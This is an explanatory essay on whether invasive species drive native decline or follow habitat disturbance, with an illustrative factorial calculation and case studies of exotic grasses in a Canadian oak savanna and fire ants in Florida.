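# Invasive species as drivers or passengers of native decline

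## Drivers, passengers and back-seat drivers: the models and how to test them

An invasive species is one that people have moved beyond its native range and that has spread and become abundant there. "Non-native" means only that people have moved the species beyond its native range. Conservation agencies spend a lot of money killing invasive plants and animals, mostly on the assumption that these species cause native ones to decline. But invaders are often most abundant where people have already damaged the habitat. Ecologists call such damage disturbance, a term that covers any change that kills organisms or alters conditions, from ploughing and damming to heavy browsing by deer. Putting out natural fires also counts, since some habitats depend on burning.

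In a meadow where foreign grasses cover most of the ground and native wildflowers have become scarce, the grasses may have crowded the flowers out. Alternatively, the flowers may have dwindled after people stopped the fires, and the grasses then took the empty ground. Or the loss of fire may have let the grasses in, and the grasses then wiped out flowers that would otherwise have survived. A survey would look the same in all three cases, but the right remedy would differ.

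In *Are invasive species the drivers of ecological change?*, Didham, Tylianakis and colleagues (2005) complained that much of the case against invaders still rested on surveys of this kind. Goossens, Ledergerber and colleagues (2026) analysed over half a million vegetation plots across Europe in a conference abstract, *Passengers, not drivers of change*. The prevalence of non-native plants from elsewhere in Europe explained 0.9% of the variation in native species richness, and the prevalence of those from outside Europe explained 1.9%. Non-native plants were associated with species-poorer plots than native plants were, but only where their cover was low. Plants that sparse could hardly have crowded out everything else, so the group infers that the habitat had degraded before they arrived. That is a sensible reading of the average, but a few species could still do severe damage in a few places,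 and no survey, however large, can show what would have grown in a plot without the invader.

### The models

MacDougall and Turkington (2005), in *Are invasive species the drivers or passengers of change in degraded ecosystems?*, named the two rival accounts. Under the driver model, the invader causes the decline, typically by competing with natives for light, water or space. Under the passenger model, the natives declined for some other reason and the invader fills the space they left. That reason may be a changed environment or recruitment limitation, a shortage of arriving seeds or young that keeps a species rare even where it could survive. Either one limits the invader less than the natives. MacDougall and Turkington tested both models in a Canadian oak savanna, where the results favoured the passenger model, though not entirely.

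Some invasive species are pure drivers, causing native declines that can be explained without habitat damage. Marks and Van Driesche (2017) give two examples. The fungus that causes chestnut blight came to North America from Asia and killed virtually every mature American chestnut, a tree that had dominated many eastern forests. The emerald ash borer, a beetle, invaded relatively unaltered ash forests in Michigan and killed the trees at a high rate.

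*Resilience of native ant community against invasion of exotic ants after anthropogenic disturbances of forest habitats* sets out an objection to the driver model as applied to species that merely take up room. If an invader is the better competitor, it should dominate every habitat it can live in, but non-native species tend to dominate roadsides, urban parks and farmland. The objection is fair but weaker than it seems, because a plant that cannot get into a closed forest may still do a lot of harm once somebody has cut a clearing.

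This possibility calls for a model between the two. Didham and colleagues (2005) treat driver and passenger as the extreme cases of a general interacting-drivers model, in which disturbance and invasion both cause natives to decline. Their effects may add up, or the two together may do more harm than the sum of each alone. Bauer (2012), in *Invasive species*, named one particular case the back-seat driver, an invader that needs or benefits from disturbance and then causes further native decline.

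Common reed in North American marshes can act as a back-seat driver. Ditching creates patches of better-aerated soil where the invasive form of the reed can take root. Marks and Van Driesche explain that once established, the reed passes air through its hollow stalks to other parts of the same clone, so it can spread into waterlogged marsh where it could not have started. Filling in the ditch at that point would not remove it. They also report that Bauer's review classes most invasive plants as back-seat drivers.

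Invaders can also change how often or how severely a habitat is disturbed, which can tip an ecosystem into a different state (Mack and D'Antonio 1998). In the Great Basin Desert, for example, cheatgrass, an annual grass introduced to the western United States, changes the fuel available to fires in a way that favours its own dominance. When an invader alters disturbance in this way, an experimenter can no longer manipulate the two independently.

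Cheatgrass also shows why it is a mistake to assign a species a permanent role. Concilio, Seastedt and Nippert (2017), in *Changing edaphic conditions and exploitation of an expanded phenological niche*, found that removing it from prairie on Colorado's Front Range did little for native plants, which makes it look like a passenger there. Roles also change over time. Marks and Van Driesche add a fourth label, the pedestrian, for a non-native species that neither results from ecological change nor causes it, and they note that many of today's drivers were pedestrians for their first century in a new range.

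The models matter in practice because they disagree about what happens when somebody intervenes.

| Model | Remove the invader only | Restore the habitat only | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Natives recover | Little change; the invader still holds natives down | Natives recover, thanks to the removal |
| Passenger | Little change | Natives recover and the invader recedes | Much the same as restoration alone |
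| Interacting drivers | Some native species recover, others do not | Partial recovery | Fullest recovery |
| Back-seat driver | Partial recovery, with a risk of reinvasion while the disturbance lasts | Partial recovery; an established invader may stay put | Fullest recovery |

Reinvasion is a risk because clearing an invader frees light, water and nutrients for the same species or another invader, as *A Long-Term Experimental Case Study of the Ecological Effectiveness and Cost Effectiveness* of controlling bitou bush in an Australian national park points out. Every "recover" in the table also depends on native seeds or young still being able to reach the site. Where they cannot, Marks and Van Driesche advise sowing or planting natives in addition to other measures.

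### Reading a factorial experiment

A removal experiment takes the invader out of some plots and compares native recovery there with untouched plots. If all the plots lie on disturbed ground, the trial can show that the invader matters there, but not whether it would have mattered on intact ground. A factorial experiment deals with this by applying two or more factors in every combination. With an invader and a disturbance there are four kinds of plot. Suppose the native plants end up at the following abundances, which are invented for the purpose:

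| | Without the invader | With the invader |
|---|---|---|
| Intact habitat | 100 | 90 |
| Disturbed habitat | 60 | 30 |

On intact ground the invader costs 10. Disturbance alone costs 40. If the two losses simply added up, plots with both would lose 50 and keep 50. They keep only 30, a loss of 70. The extra 20 is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects:

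interaction = 70 − (10 + 40) = 20

The invader causes a loss of 30 on disturbed ground (from 60 to 30) and 10 on intact ground, so the difference between its effects is again 20.

The table would look different under each model. A passenger makes no difference on either kind of ground, so the rows would be 100 and 100, then 60 and 60. A pure driver would do its damage with or without disturbance, giving something like 100 and 30 in both rows. If the effects of invader and disturbance simply added together, the last cell would be 50. The invented figures match none of these. They fit the stronger, more-than-additive form of the interacting-drivers model. Of the named roles, the back-seat driver is closest, because disturbance triples the damage the invader does. But a back-seat driver must itself need or benefit from disturbance, and testing that requires counting the invader as well as the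 native plants.

If the damage is reversible, the table also forecasts the results of management starting from the worst cell. Removing the invader raises natives from 30 to 60, restoring the habitat raises them to 90, and doing both returns them to 100. A manager with money for only one measure should therefore restore the habitat. Dividing the loss of 70 between the two causes is harder, since 20 of it occurs only when both are present.

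The size of an interaction depends on the scale of measurement. In proportions, the invader leaves 90% of the natives on intact ground and disturbance leaves 60%. If these proportions multiplied, plots with both would keep 54, so the shortfall would be 24 rather than 20. An experimenter who found exactly 54 in the last cell could correctly report either no interaction (in proportions) or a slight cushioning effect (in counts).

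*Odorous House Ants (Tapinoma sessile) as Back-Seat Drivers of Localized Ant Decline*, a survey of American ants, reports unusually clear figures: 27 ant species in natural habitat, 18 in urban habitat, and 7 in urban habitat close to nests of the odorous house ant. The ant made no difference to species richness in natural habitat. The loss is therefore about 0 species with the ant alone, 9 with urban habitat alone, and 20 with both, which makes the interaction about 11 species. However, the odorous house ant is native to North America, so it is invading cities there rather than a new continent. Nests were also not assigned to plots at random, so the ants may have settled where few rivals were left, which would produce much the same numbers.

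Not every pair of causes interacts. In *Non-interactive effects of plant invasion and landscape modification on native communities*, Gooden and French (2014) looked for an interaction between the effects of an invasive grass and surrounding land use in an endangered coastal swamp forest, and found none.

### More invaders, or more harm from each

In the invented example, disturbance raises the invader's toll from 10 to 30, but the table does not show how. In *Interactive effects of habitat modification and species invasion on native species decline*, Didham, Tylianakis and colleagues (2007) distinguish two ways this could happen. Disturbance could raise the number of invaders, which is a numerically mediated pathway, or the effect of each invader, which is a functionally moderated pathway.

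Disturbance can increase the loss of natives by raising either the number of invaders or the effect of each one. Within a plot, the loss is roughly the number of invaders multiplied by the effect per individual. If an intact plot holds 20 invaders and each reduces the native count by 0.5, the loss is 10. A disturbed plot could reach a loss of 30 with 60 invaders at 0.5 each, or with the same 20 invaders at 1.5 each. The native count would be the same in both cases, so native counts alone cannot distinguish them.

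A South African case involving springtails, tiny soil animals that live in leaf litter, seems to be of the numerical kind. Overgrazing there favours yellowbush, a native shrub that is poisonous to livestock and sheds unusually rich litter. In *Indirect effects of habitat disturbance on invasion*, Leinaas, Bengtsson and colleagues (2015) set out cages of different litters and found a European springtail about ten times as numerous in yellowbush litter as in the others, while native springtails were scarcest there. So grazing helps the invader by favouring the shrub. Whether the invader then harms the natives is less certain. The numbers of the two groups were negatively correlated at only one of the three sampling dates, and native springtails may simply do badly in yellowbush litter. The team says field manipulations are needed to confirm its conclusions.

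An example of the functional kind is Petren and Case's gecko experiment in Hawaii, which Didham and colleagues (2005) recount. An invasive gecko harmed a native one by competing for insects, but only where the insects were clumped together, as they are after people have altered the habitat. The clumping changed how much the invader's presence affected the native gecko.

The distinction affects what restoration can achieve. Suppose a manager restores the disturbed plot but the established invaders stay. If the pathway was functional, the effect of each of the 20 invaders falls back to 0.5 and natives rise to 90. If it was numerical, 60 invaders remain with an effect of 0.5 each, so the loss stays at 30 and natives stop at 70 until somebody removes the surplus invaders. Numerical back-seat drivers are therefore the most likely to need both restoration and removal.

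Buhle and Henson (2008), in *Variable impacts of an invasive marine predator on a threatened native prey*, point out that if the effect per invader varies from place to place, the sites with the most invaders may not be the worst hit, and the same control effort may achieve different things at different sites. Managers often assume instead that damage rises with abundance. Even at a single site, the effect per invader can change as invaders become crowded, so killing half of them may reverse much more or much less than half of the loss.

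Experimenters can block one of the two pathways, sometimes unintentionally. If they plant the same number of invaders in every plot and keep that number constant, disturbance cannot increase it, so any interaction they find must be functional. Such a trial could find no interaction for an invader whose only advantage is breeding faster on disturbed ground.

### What the experiments miss

The Colorado cheatgrass study shows how much can go wrong in a careful trial. Concilio and colleagues crossed three removal treatments (cheatgrass, a native wheatgrass, or nothing) with two levels of soil nitrogen and two of winter water, giving 12 combinations with five one-metre plots each, or 60 plots. To imitate the lower nitrogen of the past, they spread table sugar, which cut available nitrogen by 63% on average. After the first year's weeding, cheatgrass sprouted again in most of the watered plots,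 and they had to drop that half of the experiment for the year. In September an extreme storm left the ground so wet that watered and unwatered plots did not differ the next season. The second year of weeding was also the year after the storm, so weather and time since removal changed together. The finding that removal did little for natives is credible, but it rests on small plots and only two years, one with an average winter and the other with an exceptionally wet one.

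Longer trials can lead to different conclusions. *Decoupling of plant and microbial communities following long-term removal of an invasive grass* (2025) describes nine years of removing yellow bluestem from grassland in central Texas. Native cover and the number of plant species rebounded within one to three years, but the mix of species was still distinct after eight. A three-year trial that measured only cover would have suggested a full recovery.

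When natives fail to return after an invader is removed, the passenger model is one of several possible explanations. Another is that there may be no native seed left to sprout. Bauer, Rutherford and colleagues (2013) added native seeds and seedlings to plots with and without *Euonymus fortunei*, an invasive creeper of eastern American forests. Only weedy natives returned unaided to the cleared plots, so a trial of removal alone could have made the creeper look harmless. But very few natives grew from sown seed where the creeper remained, while transplanted seedlings established well with or without it. The creeper therefore seems to block natives at the seed stage. These were early results, and monitoring of the seedlings was still under way.

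Irreversible change can also make a driver look like a passenger. An invader may alter the soil or the fire regime so much that the habitat stays altered after the invader has gone. Konlechner, Hilton and Lord (2015) found that changes lupin had caused in a plant community persisted after the lupin was removed. Removing it by spraying herbicide over a broad area did further damage. Using native recovery as the test in a removal trial would therefore have misclassified lupin as a passenger.

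Causes that have stopped acting are even harder to detect. Suppose that hunting or pollution reduces a native animal to a small remnant and then stops, and that the remnant later succumbs to an invader that a full-sized population would have withstood. An experiment run today would correctly show that the invader is causing the decline, but it would not detect the earlier cause. Didham and colleagues (2005) consider this sort of chain especially insidious because the two causes need never overlap in time. Only historical records, or a comparison with places that escaped the hunting or pollution, can reveal the earlier cause.

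Testing every combination of factors also takes many plots. Two factors, each present or absent, need four kinds of plot, three need eight, and five need 32, or 160 plots with five of each kind. Three factors also have four interactions to estimate, three between pairs and one among all three, and the estimates become less certain when there are fewer plots of each kind. Researchers cannot replicate some factors, such as a dam or a warming climate, in one-metre plots.

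For such cases, Didham and colleagues (2005) recommend combining experiments with field surveys and path analysis, a statistical method that estimates the strength of each link in a proposed network of causes. Surveys can be informative when they measure the rival causes together. Farnsworth's study of rare plants across New England, which they cite, found that decline was associated with the disturbance and site-management variables that accompanied invasive species, and not with the presence of invaders alone. In path analysis, however, the analyst decides beforehand which links to include, and if the network omits a past cause that is no longer present, the analysis will divide its effect among the remaining causes.

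## Exotic grasses in a Canadian oak savanna

MacDougall and Turkington tested the driver and passenger models in a Garry oak savanna, a mixture of grassland and open woodland known for its spring wildflowers. Garry oak grows from California to south-western British Columbia. Lawson (2025), in *Context Dependent Effects of Deer Exclusion Across Environmental and Disturbance Gradients*, describes the savanna's climate of mild, wet winters and warm, dry summers as unique in Canada.

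Before Europeans arrived, Coast Salish peoples burned these meadows and cultivated camas, a blue-flowered bulb plant. Lysgaard (2022), in *Invasive Species Removal and Changing Fire Regimes*, credits this stewardship with the abundance of camas and other culturally important plants. Settlers ended the practice, and for about 150 years people have suppressed both lightning fires and those started by people. Farms and towns then replaced most of the savanna. Lysgaard estimates that about a tenth of the original area survives, and that less than 5% still has its native plant community intact. *Cowichan Garry Oak Preserve*, the Nature Conservancy of Canada's profile of the reserve where the experiment took place, puts the total surviving area at under 5%. Savanna on deep soil suffered most because settlers cleared it first, according to GOERT (2006), the recovery team for these ecosystems.

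Invasive plants dominate the savanna remnants. Didham and colleagues cite a count of 144 naturalised exotic plant species, about a third of the regional flora, which make up 80–90% of the plant mass. Two perennial grasses of farmland and towns, Kentucky bluegrass (*Poa pratensis*) and orchard grass (*Dactylis glomerata*), provide most of the cover. Together they covered roughly 50–80% of the ground in the study area. Both grasses spread over the same period in which the savanna lost its fires and most of its area.

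### The trial

*Does the type of disturbance matter when restoring disturbance-dependent grasslands* (MacDougall and Turkington, 2007) describes the experiment, which began in May 2000 at two sites in the Cowichan reserve, one with soil about 8 cm deep and the other with 43 cm. MacDougall and Turkington marked out ten blocks of 4 by 10 metres at each site and randomly assigned one-square-metre plots within them to weeding, mowing, burning or no treatment. In the weeded plots, they pulled out the two grasses by hand, roots included, and left the other plants. In the mown plots, they cut all the vegetation above ground and raked away the cuttings. They repeated each treatment every year, in either July or early October. Their 2005 paper covers three years of mowing and weeding, apparently on the same plots, and the 2007 paper adds burning and a fourth year. They also sowed native seed to find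 out whether natives were scarce because the grasses suppressed them or because no seed arrived.

The design crosses the treatments with season and soil depth. However, every plot lay in a fragment that had gone without regular fire for generations, so the study has no intact savanna for comparison. The burnt plots partly make up for this, since burning restores some of the old conditions.

All the treatments reduced the grasses, and July worked much better than October:

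| Share of ground covered | Deep soil | Shallow soil |
|---|---|---|
| Bluegrass, untreated plots | about 50% | 25% |
| Orchard grass, untreated plots | 16% | 26% |
| Each grass after summer treatments | under 2.5% | under 2.5% |
| Bluegrass, autumn mowing or burning | fell from 65% to 10% | fell from 25% to 11% |
| Orchard grass, autumn mowing or burning | no significant fall | no significant fall |

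MacDougall and Turkington's conference abstract *Does the type of disturbance matter* attributes the difference between the seasons to the summer sun, which killed grasses that the treatments had already damaged.

With the grasses gone, more light reached the ground and more soil lay bare. Native forbs (broad-leaved herbs, including most wildflowers) gradually replaced the grasses. Nearly all of this gain came from forbs already growing in the plots. Hardly any new perennials, native or exotic, established themselves within three years, and total plant production fell and stayed down. Of the 79 species in the trial, 36 either did not respond or declined.

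Native seedlings grown from sown seed survived in low numbers even in untreated plots under heavy grass cover, and removing the grasses significantly improved their survival. The natives could therefore grow there, but their seeds were not arriving without help.

### Why the grasses looked like passengers

MacDougall and Turkington concluded that the passenger model best explained how the grasses came to dominate. Under the driver model, native species should have regained dominance once the grasses were gone, but they did not. Many species were rare because they lacked seed, and competition alone could not explain that.

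Forbs and woody plants, the species least like the two grasses, responded most strongly to the removal. If the two grasses had dominated through competition, other grasses should have gained most, because they compete for the same resources. MacDougall and Turkington took this to mean that long-term fire suppression had decided which species were abundant, by favouring some ways of life over others, and that the capture of light, water and nutrients had mattered less.

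This last argument is weaker than it looks. A tall grass may harm a short forb more than it harms another tall grass, because it shades the forb. MacDougall's 2004 thesis, *Joint effects of competition, recruitment limitation, and fire suppression*, suggests this. In a glasshouse or field test that grew species in pairs, bluegrass won by limiting light and by sending up new shoots in the shade it had made. The treatments may also have hidden some of the benefit to similar species. California brome, a native grass that closely resembles the two invaders, declined along with them in the disturbance trial. Mowing and burning affect native and invasive grasses alike, so a native grass could lose as much from the treatment as it gained from the loss of its competitors.

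Native dominance did not recover, but this result depends partly on what one measures. In the deep-soil plots weeded in summer, the proportion of species that were native did not change significantly. But removal released exotic species as well as natives, and natives can increase without raising the proportion if exotics increase too. *Invasive perennial grasses in Quercus garryana meadows of southwestern British Columbia* (MacDougall 2002), an earlier report on the same meadows, gives more favourable results. MacDougall recorded 80 plant species before treatment, 39 of them non-native. Burning, mowing and selective removal all significantly increased both the total cover of native plants and the number of species. He still thought that new native plants were limited mainly by a lack of seed, and probably also by the dense grass.

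The thesis goes further, stating that the results "confirmed the importance of competition" in the savanna. Removing the grasses "greatly increased" the cover of native forbs. A paper published a year later favours the passenger model, but the two mostly address different questions: whether native plants would be more abundant today without the grasses, and how the grasses came to dominate. Many native plants would be more abundant, but fire suppression and the shortage of native seed seem to have mattered more in the grasses' rise to dominance. The 2005 paper also calls the effects of the grasses on the community substantial.

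The grasses reduced flowering and seed production in some native species, so fewer seeds were available to reach empty ground. Some of the recruitment limitation that counts as evidence for the passenger model is therefore an indirect effect of competition from the grasses, though the experiment does not show how much.

Didham and colleagues accepted the passenger model as a broad account of the savanna but thought the interacting-drivers model fitted the results better than a strict passenger model. Their example is common camas (*Camassia quamash*), which produced more flowering heads in shallow-soil plots after summer weeding. They warn that this response was not typical of other species or treatments, but the interacting-drivers model predicts such a mixed response.

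Results from the burnt plots favour a larger role for the grasses. Weeding removes the grasses but does not restore fire. If the lack of fire harmed natives mainly in ways unrelated to the grasses, burning should have helped them more than weeding did, but the treatments increased native plants to a similar degree. This suggests that, over a few years at least, the lack of fire harmed established natives largely by letting grass and litter build up. The inference is limited because all the treatments also cleared ground and let in light, and because four years is too short to see how fire affects trees.

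On balance, the grasses look more like back-seat drivers than passengers. They benefit from fire suppression, as their decline after burning shows, and they then inhibit many of the remaining native plants. Removing the grasses is not enough to bring back native species whose seeds no longer reach the savanna.

### The grasses as a substitute for fire

The two grasses also help native meadow plants. Without fire, shrubs and trees tend to invade a meadow and shade out its flowers. The dense grass held these woody plants back, which helped keep the savanna open. For this reason, Didham and colleagues consider the grasses less harmful than the woody plants. They add that native perennial grasses would probably have the same effect if their seeds could spread as well as those of the exotic grasses. Removing the exotic grasses without sowing native ones therefore risks losing the grassland altogether.

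The grasses can even shelter native seedlings. After the autumn treatments, which damaged the grasses less, seedlings survived better with some grass around them. Managers therefore face a conflict over timing, because July is the best month for killing the grasses but October may be better for raising seedlings among them.

A later survey suggests that managers can control invasive species without a meadow losing its open ground. Shackelford (2017), in *Understanding Ecological Response to Disturbance*, found that Garry oak meadows with more intensive management of invasive species had lost less area to woody plants, although the result depended strongly on each meadow's surroundings. This does not refute the experiment, because control programmes often target invasive shrubs, and crews that visit a meadow regularly may cut back other woody growth as well. Shackelford also observed existing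 management rather than assigning it at random.

### Deer and dry soil

Grazing by deer and sheep is another possible cause of native decline, which neither the 2002 report nor the 2005 experiment tested. Black-tailed deer are native, but their numbers have grown as people have killed off predators, hunted deer less and broken up the forest. Gonzales and Arcese (2008), in *Herbivory more limiting than competition on early and established native plants*, cite densities of 7–15 deer per square kilometre in the 1940s and 10–25 more recently, and more than 15 is enough to overgraze the land.

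Researchers ran two factorial experiments in oak meadows on Salt Spring Island, east of Vancouver Island. They fenced some plots against deer and sheep and left others open. In half of each group, they cut back the neighbouring plants and cleared the litter. One experiment used 56 plots with transplanted camas bulbs, seedlings of the annual seablush, and acorns. The other used 16 smaller plots with seeds of five native herbs.

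Grazing did far more harm than competition. In plots open to grazing, camas bulbs gained less mass and there were fewer seablush stems. By 2006, native lilies already in the meadow averaged about 12 flowers in fenced plots and fewer than one in open plots. Among the plants grown from seed, grazing reduced great camas, blue-eyed Mary, seablush and oak. Of these seed-grown plants, only yarrow did better where the neighbours had been cut back. For the transplanted camas and seablush, Gonzales and Arcese detected no effect of competition and no interaction between competition and grazing.

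Given this result, grazing could account for some of the apparent shortage of seed in the Cowichan trial, because seedlings that deer eat before anyone counts them look much like seedlings that never came up. Under the passenger model, grazing is another candidate for what harmed the native plants before the grasses filled the space.

The experiment probably understates competition. The seed experiment had only four plots for each of its four combinations, enough to reveal a large effect but not a modest one. The researchers cut the neighbouring plants only twice a year, when the herbs under study had died back. The cut plots had more light and soil moisture than the uncut ones, but some competition remained. The researchers suggest that grazing may be heavier, or the soil shallower, on Salt Spring than at the Vancouver Island sites. Shallow soil alone is a doubtful explanation, because the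 natives at Cowichan responded more strongly on the shallow site, although that site had more native species to begin with. Lawson also found that the effects of excluding deer on Galiano Island depend on the context.

The Cowichan trial detected no change in soil moisture after removal, but there is also some evidence that it missed a form of competition. *Exotic Grasses Reduce Infiltration and Moisture Availability in a Temperate Oak Savanna* (2022) reports data from the same reserve, where probes measured moisture at three depths every four hours from February to October 2007. The plots were part of a five-year restoration trial at ten sites between Oregon and Vancouver Island, described in *Regional Strategies for Restoring Invaded Prairies* by the Institute for Applied Ecology and The Nature Conservancy. At a depth of 20 cm, soil under exotic grasses held less water than soil in adjacent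 plots where herbicide had removed them. Near the surface, it held more water on average but dried about twice as fast in the four days after rain. The most likely explanation is that the exotic grasses keep drawing water after the natives have died back for the summer. This is a plausible mechanism for harm, but two pairs of plots and one season of data are not enough to show how large the harm is.

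### Burning and removal in practice

The Cowichan results gave managers reason to hope that they could mow instead of burn, which is safer near houses, but conservationists have gone back to fire. Nature Conservancy of Canada's *How to burn a meadow* describes the third large prescribed burn at the reserve, in late September. That is close to the October date when burning did not significantly reduce orchard grass in the trial. Autumn burns may be easier to control, but the trial gives little reason to expect them to remove both grasses.

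Results from other sites are mixed. *Restoring anthropogenic fires to Garry oak ecosystems (2020)*, which centred on Tumbo Island, found that both exotic and native species increased overall between 2010 and 2018, while burning had a net negative effect. Fire can also expose vulnerability hidden by years of fire suppression. In *Diversity loss with persistent human disturbance increases vulnerability to ecosystem collapse*, MacDougall, McCann and colleagues (2013) found that persistent human disturbance can remove plant species while making some ecosystem functions more stable, much as in a productive farm field. This loss of species also makes irreversible collapse more likely when conditions suddenly change.

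The longest removal effort with published results was at Mill Hill, a park near Victoria, where managers spent 13 years removing a different invader, the introduced shrub Scotch broom. Lysgaard found that the largest change was an increase in other introduced species, and that the gains among natives were not statistically significant. An accidental wildfire in the same park favoured sweet vernal grass, another exotic, and reduced camas. The conference abstract on the Cowichan trial had reported a similar effect on a smaller scale, with previously rare exotic species spreading on shallow soil after mowing or burning opened up the ground.

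The Mill Hill results concern broom rather than bluegrass, so they do not settle whether the Cowichan grasses were drivers or passengers. A weak native response after 13 years could mean that broom had done little harm, or that other invaders took the space before native plants could. The increase in other introduced species makes the second explanation at least as likely. Lysgaard recommends combining removal with low-intensity fire, herbicide and sowing native seed, and argues that Coast Salish peoples should lead the work or take a direct part in it.

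## Fire ants and ploughed ground in the south-eastern United States

MacDougall and Turkington removed grasses from savanna that was already damaged. Joshua King and Walter Tschinkel, two ant ecologists working in northern Florida, have both removed and added the red imported fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*. They killed colonies on damaged ground, and they dug up live colonies and moved them to places where the ant does not normally occur.

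The fire ant arrived in Mobile, Alabama, from South America in about 1935 and spread across the south-eastern United States from about 1950 to the late 1970s. It is most abundant in pastures and along roadsides. *Experimental evidence for weak effects of fire ants* (King and Tschinkel, 2013) reports that it is rare or absent in most intact habitats.

For decades, most biologists thought that fire ants displaced native ants by competition. Fire ant colonies are large and aggressive, so they can find food sooner than their rivals and take it by force. The best-known evidence came from Porter and Savignano, who in 1990 reported extreme declines in native ants during the first phase of an invasion. *Landscape corridors can increase invasion by an exotic species* (Resasco, Haddad and colleagues, 2014) describes how Morrison sampled the same sites 12 years later and found that fire ants had become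 scarcer and native ants had partly recovered. The driver model predicts that natives will recover when the invader declines, although this recovery also means that much of the damage was temporary. But nobody had tested the competition explanation by manipulating the fire ants.

### Killing fire ants in a pasture

King and Tschinkel (2006), in *Experimental evidence that the introduced fire ant ... does not competitively suppress co-occurring ants*, studied a cattle pasture near Tallahassee where fire ants had lived for nearly 50 years. They marked out ten plots of 40 by 40 metres and chose five at random for fire ant removal. In 2004 and 2005 they killed the colonies in those five plots by driving a stick down through each nest and pouring in water at 70–85 °C from 20-litre buckets. They avoided insecticide because it persists in the food chain (many ants eat dead fire ants) and because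 using it to clear the ground can help fire ants re-establish.

The removal plots had held an average of 31 colonies each. Hot water reduced the number of colonies by 70% and the number of large colonies by 93%. Traps sunk into the soil still caught fire ant workers, though 60% fewer than in the untouched plots, because neighbouring colonies kept foraging into the removal plots and new colonies kept appearing.

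Other ants did not increase in total number or in number of species, and no single species changed significantly. At least some species had time to respond, since one of them, the introduced *Pheidole obscurithorax*, had increased its nest density more than sixfold in two years in similar habitat nearby. In the untouched plots, other ants were more numerous where fire ants were more numerous. There were only five such plots, but the pattern suggests that all the ants were responding to the same conditions.

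This result supports the passenger view, but the community had few native ants left. Six introduced species made up 89% of the other ants. The native fire ant *Solenopsis geminata* was absent. It lives much as the invader does, so it stood to gain most from the invader's decline. The trial shows that fire ants were not suppressing the ants that now live in a Florida pasture, but it doesn't rule out that fire ants drove out other species decades earlier.

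An older survey makes that less likely. Van Pelt studied ants in north and central Florida before the invasion. On disturbed ground he found much the same species as King and Tschinkel did, and most natives were already scarce. He collected by hand instead of trapping, so the comparison is rough. Later trapping in the region found 40–50 ant species in plots of undisturbed habitat and 16–20 in disturbed habitat. Ploughing and clearing could have caused this difference even without fire ants.

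### Adding fire ants to intact forest

For their next trial, King and Tschinkel needed a place where native ants were still abundant. They chose the pine flatwoods of the Apalachicola National Forest, where scattered pines stand over dense ground cover. Tschinkel and King (2008), in *Fire ants (Solenopsis invicta) and native ants, Part 1*, report that these flatwoods have no fire ants until somebody disturbs them.

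The researchers used a factorial design. They mowed some plots, ploughed others and left the rest alone. Within each of these groups, they planted mature fire ant colonies in some plots, put soil without ants into holes in others, and added nothing to the rest. The soil-only plots tested whether digging itself had an effect. They repeated the nine combinations at five sites, for a total of 45 plots, and monitored them for three years.

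Planting colonies raised the number of fire ants. In 2006, the last year, traps caught an average of 24 fire ants each in the plots with added colonies and 1.5 elsewhere, according to *The Role of Habitat in the Persistence of Fire Ant Populations* (Tschinkel and King, 2013).

King and Tschinkel (2008) report in *Fire ants and native ants, Part 2* that ploughing alone greatly reduced the abundance and diversity of native ants. Fire ants reduced some native species but not others. Ploughing and fire ants together did more harm than either alone. This does not establish an interaction, because the combined harm would also be greater if the two effects simply added up or even partly overlapped.

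King and Tschinkel (2008) concluded from this trial, in *Experimental evidence that human impacts drive fire ant invasions and ecological change*, that human activity was the primary driver of both the invasion and the harm to native communities. They came to describe fire ants as largely passengers.

The undisturbed plots do not fit that label, because added fire ants reduced native ants there too. In their 2013 paper on the savanna, King and Tschinkel called the effect roughly equivalent to ploughing. In *Fire ants are drivers of biodiversity loss*, Stuble, Chick and colleagues (2013) read approximate figures off the published graphs. Between 2004 and 2006, undisturbed plots with added fire ants went from about 29 native species to 24, and ploughed plots without added fire ants went from about 27 to 23. These are changes over time, so some of each loss might also have occurred in untouched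 plots. But they show that "primary driver" is hard to justify from species counts alone.

King and Tschinkel reply that the harm in undisturbed plots was probably an artefact of the experiment, because it lasted only as long as they kept adding colonies. Over three years they planted about 65 colonies in each undisturbed plot, and by 2006 about 10 were alive. Part of that loss came from the method, because it is difficult to catch the queen while digging up a colony, and a colony without a queen soon dies wherever it is. They estimate that only half of the transplanted colonies had one. If about 30 of the 65 had queens, roughly a third of the viable colonies survived in undisturbed plots, compared with about half in mown and ploughed ones.

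So fire ants can harm native ants in intact flatwoods, but they seldom colonise them on their own. When King and Tschinkel left fire ants to spread unaided, the ants colonised mainly the ploughed plots. The 2008 results therefore fit the back-seat driver model better than the passenger model. The pasture result is compatible with this, because freshly ploughed forest probably still has native ants for fire ants to displace, while an old pasture has few.

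King and Tschinkel think the harm falls mainly on native fire ants and on medium-sized species of *Pheidole*, a genus that includes some of the most common ants in the flatwoods. Where those species are absent, even a large number of invasive fire ants might have no measurable effect.

### The savanna trial and the exchange of 2013

Fire ants do live in some intact habitats, including a wet pine savanna in the floodplain of the Apalachicola River, on the western edge of the same forest. Their density there is about a sixth of that in pastures. King and Tschinkel assigned five plots in the savanna to each of four treatments: adding fire ant colonies, removing colonies with hot water, adding only soil, and leaving the plots untouched. The trial ran from 2004 to 2006, and their traps caught 67,119 ants of 49 species.

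The abundance and number of species of other ants did not differ significantly between treatments in any year. King and Tschinkel concluded that fire ants had little effect in this habitat.

However, the treatments had barely changed the number of fire ants. The savanna's clay soil kept the hot water from reaching many of the nest chambers, and the removal plots ended up with about as many fire ants as the untouched ones. King and Tschinkel planted 234 colonies in the addition plots but found only 66 there at the end, including those that would have been there anyway. They estimated survival at around 15%. Fire ant numbers differed significantly only in the first year, and only between the addition and removal plots. Plots that received soil alone had about as many fire ants as plots that received colonies.

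Stuble and colleagues argued in reply that the manipulation had failed and that the trial therefore could not show the effect of fire ants. They estimated that fire ants still made up about a third of the ants caught in the removal plots in 2006. No plot was free of fire ants, so nobody knows what the native community would look like without them. Even a low density might suppress native ants, in which case all four treatments would look alike.

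They are right about the savanna, because a trial cannot measure the effect of something it did not change. In *Invasive ants*, their introduction to the exchange, the journal editors Hill, Rosengaus and colleagues (2013) mention a roughly fivefold difference in fire ant numbers across treatments in the first year. But one season is a short time for native ants to respond, and there were only five plots of each kind.

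Stuble and colleagues made the same criticism of the 2008 trial, but it is much weaker there. The plots without added colonies contained a few fire ants, but traps caught sixteen times as many in the plots with added colonies, and native ants declined in those plots. Their objection about scale applies to all the removal trials. Fire ants have occupied the region for decades and may have made some native species rare across all of it. If so, clearing fire ants from a plot 40 metres wide for three years would achieve little, because no native colonists would be near enough to reach it. As in the oak savanna, this recruitment limitation can make a driver look like a passenger.

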